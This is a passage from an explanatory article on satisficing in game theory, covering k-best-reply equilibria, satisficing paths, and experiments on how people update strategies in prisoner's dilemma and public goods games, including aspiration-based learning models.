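In a tie, both players are using their second-best reply, so all three ties are satisficing equilibria. Whenever somebody wins, the loser is using their worst reply, so none of the other six outcomes qualifies.

Every two-player game with three actions each has an equilibrium of this kind. Each player has one worst reply to each of the opponent's three actions, which rules out three of the nine outcomes. The two players together rule out at most six, so at least three remain. With four actions each, the same argument guarantees an equilibrium if players accept any of their three best replies (k = 3), but some games have none if players accept only their two best (k = 2).

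Such exceptions are rare when there are many players. If every ranking of replies is equally likely, only about 63% of large games have a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, but nearly all have an outcome in which at most one player uses a second-best reply and everyone else uses a best reply. Real games are not drawn at random, so these proportions do not measure how often the problem arises in practice.

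### What would refute it

If an experimenter knows how a player ranks the outcomes of a three-action game, seeing the player choose the worst reply once is enough to refute k = 2. If the ranking is unknown, the experimenter needs to observe repeated choices against the same opposing action. If the player uses all three actions at different times and their preferences have not changed, they must have chosen the worst reply at least once, so k = 2 is false. Using only two of the actions would be consistent with k = 2.

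Pradelski and Tarbush give an efficient procedure for finding the smallest k that fits a set of choices. The procedure requires data on how people choose when different actions are available, and Pradelski and Tarbush know of no study that provides such data. In two-action games such as the prisoner's dilemma, k = 2 allows either action, so no observation could refute it.

The test also cannot establish why a player has a particular k. One possible reason is limited search. A player who examines any nine of ten actions and takes the best is certain to get one of the top two. A player who examines only three is certain only to get one of the top eight. So when there are many actions, k = 2 may describe a fairly thorough searcher, while describing someone who stops early may require a much larger k.

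### Rank and distance from the best

Another way to relax best replies is *ε-equilibrium*, in which each player accepts any action whose payoff is within a fixed distance of the best. The two criteria can give very different results. In a game that Arad and Rubinstein published in 2012, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

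| Requests | Payoffs | Largest shortfall from a best reply | Lower-ranked player's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 11 | 12 and 31 | 8 | 9th best |
| 11 and 11 | 11 and 11 | 9 | 10th best |
| 19 and 20 | 39 and 20 | 18 | 2nd best |
| 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 19 | 2nd best |

When both players request 20, each falls 19 short of the 39 they could get by requesting 19, but no other request would pay more than 20. When both request 11, each falls only 9 short of the best payoff, but all nine other requests would pay more. A small permitted distance from the best payoff therefore selects low requests, while a small k selects high ones.

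In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, people mostly made high requests. This favours explanations based on the rank of payoffs over those based on how far payoffs fall short. But the game's mixed Nash equilibrium also fits the data, so the experiment does not show that people were satisficing. Pradelski and Tarbush's criterion uses only the rank of payoffs, so it leaves out something important if being one shekel short feels very different to people from being 19 short.

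### Paths on which satisfied players stay

In a *satisficing path*, players who are already using a best reply keep their strategy at each step, while the others may switch to any strategy, even a worse one. Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* that every finite game has such a path from any starting point to a Nash equilibrium. Earlier work had established this for two-player games and some symmetric games.

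In matching pennies, Player 1 wins if the coins match. Players who always switch to a best reply cycle through the same outcomes, because each switch makes the other player want to switch. The next table shows a path that avoids this cycle.

| Step | Player 1 chooses heads | Player 2 chooses heads | Not using a best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | player 2 |
| 2 | 100% | 25% | both |
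| 3 | 50% | 50% | neither |

Player 2's best reply in step 1 is to switch entirely to tails. If player 2 switches only most of the way, player 2 remains dissatisfied and player 1 becomes dissatisfied too. Both are then free to move and can go straight to the equilibrium.

The general proof uses the same idea. Yongacoglu and colleagues change the strategies of dissatisfied players in ways that make more players dissatisfied, until no such change is possible. They show that the dissatisfied players can then reach an equilibrium in one step.

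The theorem guarantees that a path exists, but not that players will find it. In the example, both players would have to choose exactly 50% at the same time. Some learning algorithms make the search easier by letting players keep their current strategy if it is within a small distance of a best reply, and otherwise try one at random.

### Different meanings of "satisfied"

Yongacoglu and colleagues count a player as satisfied only when no other strategy would give a higher payoff, which is a much stricter criterion than Simon's "good enough". In the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, their criterion and an aspiration level of A = 2 give opposite results.

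| A player stays if | Mutual cooperation (3 each) | Mutual defection (1 each) |
|---|---|---|
| the payoff is at least 2 | stays | switches |
| the action is a best reply | may switch | stays |
| the action is one of the two best replies | stays | stays |
| the payoff is within 1 point of the best reply's | stays | stays |

The criteria also require different information. A player has to know the payoffs of the alternatives to tell whether an action is a best reply, or how far it falls short of one. A player with an aspiration level can judge an action without knowing them. A player can use one of the k best replies without knowing its rank, but a researcher who wants to measure k has to rank the actions.

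## Experiments on how people change strategy in games

Only copying requires players to know what others earn, so experimenters can compare it with aspiration-based switching by varying whether players see each other's earnings. They can also check which rule better predicts what players do next.

### Copying better-paid neighbours

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, put 400 students into groups of 16 and arranged each group on a virtual four-by-four grid. Opposite edges were joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, a student chose to cooperate or defect and used that action against all four. The payoffs matched the running example (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), and each point was worth 10 cents. In 15 groups people kept the same neighbours, and in the other 10 the computer moved everyone to a new position each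 round.

One simple rule is to copy the neighbour who earned the most, or to keep one's own action if no neighbour earned more. Among students with fixed neighbours, 62% of choices fitted this rule at the start, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Traulsen and colleagues reproduced the average level of cooperation with simulated players who chose at random 76% of the time in the first round and otherwise copied their highest-earning neighbour. The share of random choices then fell by about 4% a round, to roughly 30% by the end.

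Cooperation began at about 70% and declined similarly whether or not people kept their neighbours. The stable clusters of cooperators that appear in many grid simulations did not form.

The data also allow a rough check of win-stay lose-shift. When a student and all four neighbours had chosen the same action, the student had no different action to copy. The table compares how often students switched in these cases with the rate the rule predicts for A = 2.

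| Everyone nearby | Payoff per neighbour | Predicted to switch | Switched | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperated | 3 | 0% | 28% | 45 |
| defected | 1 | 100% | 25% | 1,400 |

Students switched about as often after a payoff of 3 as after a payoff of 1. The switching rate for cooperators is based on few cases, but the rate for defectors is precise and far below 100%. Perhaps most students found 1 good enough. Or they may have disliked it but realised that cooperating alone would earn them nothing, which players in aspiration models do not consider.

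Students were more likely to switch actions the further their earnings fell behind those of a neighbour using the other action. This looks like copying, but some students may have switched because they were dissatisfied with their own earnings. For example, a cooperator with four defecting neighbours earns nothing, and may switch regardless of what the neighbours earned.

### Hiding what the neighbours earn

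Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, separated these explanations by hiding neighbours' payoffs from some participants. Their 144 participants played 50 rounds on the same kind of grid, with T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Everyone saw their own earnings and what their neighbours had done. Eighty also saw their neighbours' earnings. The other 64 could not work these out, because they depended partly on people those participants could not see.

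In both groups, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within ten rounds. The groups differed in when people switched. These are the switching probabilities that follow from Grujić and Lenaerts' regression:

| Neighbours' lead over the player | Neighbours' payoffs hidden | Neighbours' payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 24% | 18% |
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| +10 points | 35% | 44% |

People who could not see their neighbours' payoffs still switched more when they were behind, probably because players who are behind tend to have earned little themselves. Showing the payoffs more than doubled the effect in the regression. This is fairly good evidence that other people's success affects switching, although Grujić and Lenaerts note that seeing a richer neighbour might provoke an emotional reaction instead of deliberate copying. They also treated every decision as a separate data point,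 even though 144 people made about 50 decisions each, so their estimates are less certain than they appear.

Earlier experiments had found little or no copying. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), another grid experiment, found no evidence that people copied the best-paid neighbour. Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007) compared people who saw each neighbour's payoff with people who saw only the average payoff for each action, and found no difference. But both groups could see which action paid better and could therefore copy it.

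Aguilar-Janita and colleagues justify their aspiration model by citing experiments, which they say suggest that people change strategy mainly because of their own expectations and not by imitation. The claim about expectations goes further than the experiments support. A failure to find copying is not evidence for an aspiration level, and people on the grids switched often even when they had no better-paid neighbour.

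### Learning from one's own payoff

People who know nothing about the other players can learn only from their own results. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) describes a public goods game that works this way. Participants decide how many coins to put into a virtual "black box" that gives an uncertain return. They do not know that they are in a group of people making the same decision, or that the group's contributions are multiplied and shared out among its members.

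In the first such experiment, people put in about 40 to 50% of their coins at the start and about 15% by round 16. Contributions fell by about as much when people knew they were playing a public goods game and could see what the others gave. People facing a black box don't know there are other players, so their contributions can't fall because they are disappointed in others, which is how researchers often explain the decline.

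Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, compared several rules for how individuals might have adjusted their contributions. The rule that fitted best was one in which people try to increase their own income. People responded to the others' contributions when they saw only those contributions, but not when they also saw the others' payoffs.

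In *Learning in a black box* (2016), the same researchers and Peyton Young looked more closely at how people searched. People adjusted their contributions differently depending on whether their payoff had just risen or fallen, even when they had full information about the game. This resembles an aspiration level that always equals the previous payoff, a rule that made cooperation hard to sustain in Posch and colleagues' model.

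Learning is harder when a person's own choice has little influence on their payoff. Burton-Chellew and West tested this with computerised partners who contributed between 0 and 20 coins at random. The correlations in the table assume that the participant also chose at random.

| Group size | Return to each member per coin | Correlation between own input and payoff | Average input after 16 rounds | After 40 rounds |
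|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.73 | 4.7 coins | not tested |
| 12 | 0.4 | −0.41 | 9.7 coins | 5.4 coins |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.17 | 9.4 coins | 6.2 coins |

In the two harder versions, people had learned almost nothing after 16 rounds but learned with more time. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021) tested the same idea on data from 237 published games and found that contributions fell more slowly where the link between contributing and earning was weaker.

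A satisficer could also have kept moving toward zero, the most profitable input, so this movement doesn't show that these people were maximising. Suppose someone in the easiest version only wants to end each round with at least the 20 coins they started with. If they put in 10, they get 22 on average but end up with fewer than 20 in about 27% of rounds, and each shortfall gives them a reason to try something else. If they put in nothing, they never fall short, so a player with A = 20 who tries different inputs would end up at zero.

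### Separating payoffs from other people's choices

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, kept the ordinary instructions and changed only the feedback, whereas a black box removes a lot of information at once. They put 616 participants in Lausanne into groups of four for nine rounds. Each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to every member, so contributors lost money on each unit they gave.

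| Feedback after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21 | 1.0 percentage points |
| others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 points |
| own payoff | 40 | 3.6 points |
| both | 40 | 3.4 points |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% when people saw only their own payoff, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only the others' contributions. The most informative comparison is between the second row and the last. Showing people their payoff made contributions fall significantly faster, even though anyone who understands the game can calculate that payoff from the contributions.

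Many participants did not understand the game. In a separate round with computer partners, where contributing benefited no one, 82% still contributed. Afterwards, only 25% correctly answered that the most profitable contribution did not depend on what others gave. Seeing their payoffs probably taught people how the game worked.

These experiments show that people react to their own results. Copying successful neighbours cannot explain behaviour in games where nobody sees another person's payoff. But the experiments do not establish that people divide their results into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones.

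### Win-stay lose-shift in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The rules are easier to tell apart in the prisoner's dilemma, because they predict different actions after particular outcomes. The table gives a player's next move under four rules.

| Last round | Payoff | Win-stay lose-shift, A = 2 | The same rule, A = 0.5 | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | 3 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
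| only the other defected | 0 | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| only the player defected | 4 | defect | defect | cooperate | defect |
| both defected | 1 | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |

*Grim trigger* cooperates until someone defects, then always defects. After a round in which the player cooperated, all four rules give the same next move. Researchers can therefore distinguish them only by what people do after defecting, especially whether they return to cooperation after mutual defection.

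Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, classified about 70% of participants as playing a strategy like win-stay lose-shift and 30% as playing a generous form of tit-for-tat. The first group lost less to defectors and took advantage of cooperators more readily than strict win-stay lose-shift players would have.

Later work has been less favourable to win-stay lose-shift. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked people to design a strategy that would then play for them. People commonly chose tit-for-tat and grim trigger, but not win-stay lose-shift. The results may differ partly because Wedekind and Milinski sorted people into only two types, so they would have assigned anyone who used another strategy to the closer type. People may also design a strategy more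 deliberately than they play, though Dal Bó and Fréchette found that asking for strategies hardly changed behaviour.

### Moody conditional cooperation

In group experiments, people often cooperate more when others cooperated in the previous round, which researchers call conditional cooperation. Several prisoner's dilemma experiments on networks found a variant called *moody conditional cooperation*, in which people responded this way only if they had cooperated themselves. Those who had defected were about equally likely to cooperate next however many of their neighbours had cooperated, or slightly less likely when more neighbours had.

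A person's last action can affect their next choice much more than their neighbours' actions do. In Grujić and Lenaerts' regression, having cooperated in the previous round raised the chance of cooperating by 35 percentage points, while having four cooperating neighbours instead of none raised it by only 11.

Ezaki and colleagues showed that players who never observe others can produce moody conditional cooperation, even though it looks like a rule for responding to others. They simulated 100 players on a grid who used the Bush-Mosteller rule with a fixed aspiration level. The payoffs matched the running example, except that T was 5. Each player knew only their own action and their average payoff per neighbour.

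The next table shows how one round changes the intentions of a player who starts equally likely to cooperate or defect. It uses a sensitivity of β = 0.4, one of the values in the simulations.

| Player's last action | Neighbours who cooperated | Chance of cooperating next, A = 0.5 | Chance of cooperating next, A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperated | 0 of 4 | 40% | 17% |
| cooperated | 2 of 4 | 69% | 40% |
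| cooperated | 4 of 4 | 88% | 69% |
| defected | 0 of 4 | 40% | 69% |
| defected | 2 of 4 | 12% | 31% |
| defected | 4 of 4 | 3% | 8% |

With A = 0.5, the full simulation produces the moody pattern. A cooperator is more satisfied when more neighbours cooperate, and so becomes more likely to cooperate again. A defector is satisfied whatever happens and becomes more likely to defect. Most players who have just defected were already unlikely to cooperate, so the number of cooperating neighbours has little further effect on what they do.

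When A = 2, the level that win-stay lose-shift needs, and no neighbour cooperates, a simulated player who defected is dissatisfied and becomes likely to cooperate, while one who cooperated becomes likely to defect. In the experiments, by contrast, people with no cooperating neighbours were more likely to cooperate if they had cooperated before.

Ezaki and colleagues found the moody pattern when the aspiration level A was between S (0) and P (1) and β was not too small. The pattern also appeared on other networks, and when up to half of the players always defected. Players with such an aspiration level behave roughly like a forgetful version of grim trigger: they stop cooperating after being exploited but rarely stop defecting. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved this way as protection against those who always defect. A later paper, *Reinforcement learning account of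 network reciprocity*, reports that the same kind of learning approximately explains when fixed networks increase human cooperation.

But the 2016 simulation only reproduced a pattern that was already known. An earlier model by Cimini and Sánchez had also reproduced it, with an aspiration level between P and R. Ezaki and colleagues object that the moody pattern was built into that model, because its players adjusted how strongly they responded to their neighbours. Still, two aspiration models with different thresholds could match the same experimental pattern, so a direct test had to compare such models with individual people's choices.

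### Rival models and real players

Horita, Takezawa and colleagues ran that test with 200 students at Hokkaido University in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (2017). Each student played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 of a public goods game, both in groups of four. Half kept the same partners throughout each game, and the other half had new partners every round.

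Horita and colleagues then fitted four models to the choices. Two describe how players respond to their partners' last actions, and one of these also takes into account the player's own last action. The other two, the Bush-Mosteller rule and the Roth-Erev model, are learning models. The Roth-Erev model strengthens an action according to its payoff, without using an aspiration level. The table gives each model's score on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and scores can be compared only within a column.

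| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, same partners | Prisoner's dilemma, new partners | Public goods, same partners | Public goods, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 2,423 | 2,279 | 1,316 | 757 |
| Moody conditional cooperation | 2,037 | 1,869 | 715 | −160 |
| Bush-Mosteller | 1,901 | 1,522 | 820 | −218 |
| Roth-Erev | 1,899 | 1,611 | 745 | −222 |

The learning models did better than the moody rule in three of the four cases. A fifth model, used only for the public goods game, assumed that people keep moving in whichever direction last increased their payoff, and it fitted worst. This result conflicts with those of Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, and Horita and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to different ways of comparing models.

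The fitted aspiration levels are a bigger problem for the aspiration account. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator earned 10 yen plus 10 for each cooperating partner, and a defector earned 25 yen plus the same bonus. The best-fitting aspiration level was below 10 yen, the lowest possible payoff, so every outcome counted as satisfactory in the model. A higher payoff strengthened the last action more, but no payoff was low enough to discourage it. This behavior isn't win-stay lose-shift, and the aspiration level is outside the range that worked in Ezaki and colleagues' simulations. The Roth-Erev model, which has no threshold, did about as well overall.

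The students also behaved differently from the earlier pattern. When they kept the same partners, they cooperated more if their partners had cooperated, even if they had just defected themselves. Having cooperated before raised their overall level of cooperation but did not determine whether they responded to their partners. When partners changed each round, this response disappeared in the prisoner's dilemma.

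Differences between people may explain both the low thresholds and the good fit of the learning models. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, between 25% and 45% of players almost always chose the same action. A person who defects in every round appears satisfied with any payoff, so such players would have lowered the single aspiration level that Horita and colleagues estimated for all 100 people in each condition. The learning models can also capture lasting habits because they carry forward information from each person's earlier rounds, while the conditional rules use only the last round.

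### Asking sellers what they aspire to

Researchers can ask people for their aspiration levels instead of inferring them from behaviour. Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009), in *Satisficing in sales competition*, did this with 128 students in Jena who played sellers in two-seller markets. In each period, sellers chose a quantity to sell, predicted their competitor's quantity and stated what profit would satisfy them, all separately for weak, medium and strong demand.

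In the medium market, the price was 24 minus the total quantity sold. Suppose a seller plans to sell 6 units and expects the competitor to sell 8. The price would be 10 and the profit 60. If the seller aspires to a profit of 63, the three answers are inconsistent because the expected profit is too low. The seller can plan to sell 7 units instead, which would bring in 63, or predict that the competitor will sell only 7, which would bring in 66. The seller can also lower the aspiration to 60.

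For the first 12 periods, the software let sellers continue only once their answers were consistent with each other. Of 4,608 sets of answers, 1,044 were inconsistent at first. When sellers revised them, 66% of the changes were to the aspiration, and about 17% each were to the quantity and the prediction.

In the next 12 periods, sellers could ignore the warning. They received it for 1,368 sets of answers and revised only 150 of them, again mostly by changing their aspirations. Still, more than 60% of sellers in each period ended up with aspirations they expected to reach in all three markets.

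These sellers changed their aspiration levels more readily than their actions, whereas most game models assume that a player who falls short changes action at once and adjusts the aspiration level slowly, if at all. However, the sellers revised their plans before learning what they had earned, so they were correcting an inconsistent plan rather than reacting to a bad result. Changing the aspiration was also the easiest way to satisfy the software, since a new quantity required some calculation.

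The payment scheme may also have affected the answers. Half of the time, sellers were paid according to their aspirations: they received the profit they had aspired to if they earned at least that much, and otherwise the highest of their other aspirations that did not exceed their profit. This gave cautious sellers a reason to state low aspirations. Among sellers whose answers were consistent with each other, 94% stated at least one aspiration below the profit they expected. These low aspirations might have been safe bets rather than the lowest profits the sellers would have found satisfactory.

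### People paired with a satisficing algorithm

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall et al., 2018) had people play games with S#, a much more elaborate relative of the S-algorithm. S# uses an aspiration level to choose among ready-made strategies and also exchanges messages with its partner.

Without messages, people seldom established lasting cooperation with either the algorithm or each other. Messages made cooperation much more common, and people then cooperated with the algorithm about as well as with other people. So a satisficing algorithm can cooperate with people, but messages were an important part of its success. The experiment was not designed to test whether the people also satisficed.

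### Why switching does not reveal an aspiration level

Estimating an aspiration level from switching is difficult even with plenty of data. In the aspiration dynamics formula, the chance of switching depends on β(A − payoff), so a low aspiration level (A) with a weak reaction to payoffs (β) can produce the same switching rate as a higher aspiration level with a stronger reaction. The students in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment switched 25% of the time after a payoff of 1, which is close to what the formula gives both for A = −0.1 with β = 1 and for A = 0.8 with β = 5.

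β determines how much the switching rate changes between payoffs, so comparing different payoffs should settle the matter. But those students switched almost equally often after payoffs of 1 and 3. If the formula is taken literally, payoffs hardly mattered to them, and the data contain almost no information about A.

Very different individual behavior can also produce the same average. If people switch 25% of the time on average, everyone could be content with a payoff of 1 and experiment a quarter of the time. Or a quarter of the people could be dissatisfied and always switch, while the rest never do. Or everyone might start out wanting 2, switch often, and gradually get used to 1. A model with one fixed aspiration level for everyone cannot distinguish these cases, but following each person over time would help to separate them.

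A good fit also doesn't show that anyone is using a threshold. As the earlier table shows, someone who deliberately punishes defection with grim trigger makes the same moves as a satisficer with A = 0.5 who starts by cooperating, even though the satisficer may not know that another player exists.

An experimenter could distinguish them by adding 2 points to every payoff partway through the game. Mutual defection would then give 3 points instead of 1. A player with a fixed aspiration of 2 would find every outcome good enough and stop switching. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger would not change, because they depend only on players' past moves. People who copy neighbours with higher payoffs would not change either, because the differences in payoffs would stay the same. The first few rounds after the change would be the most informative, before people got used to the higher payoffs. Asking each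 person beforehand what payoff they considered good enough would let the experimenter predict who should stop switching.
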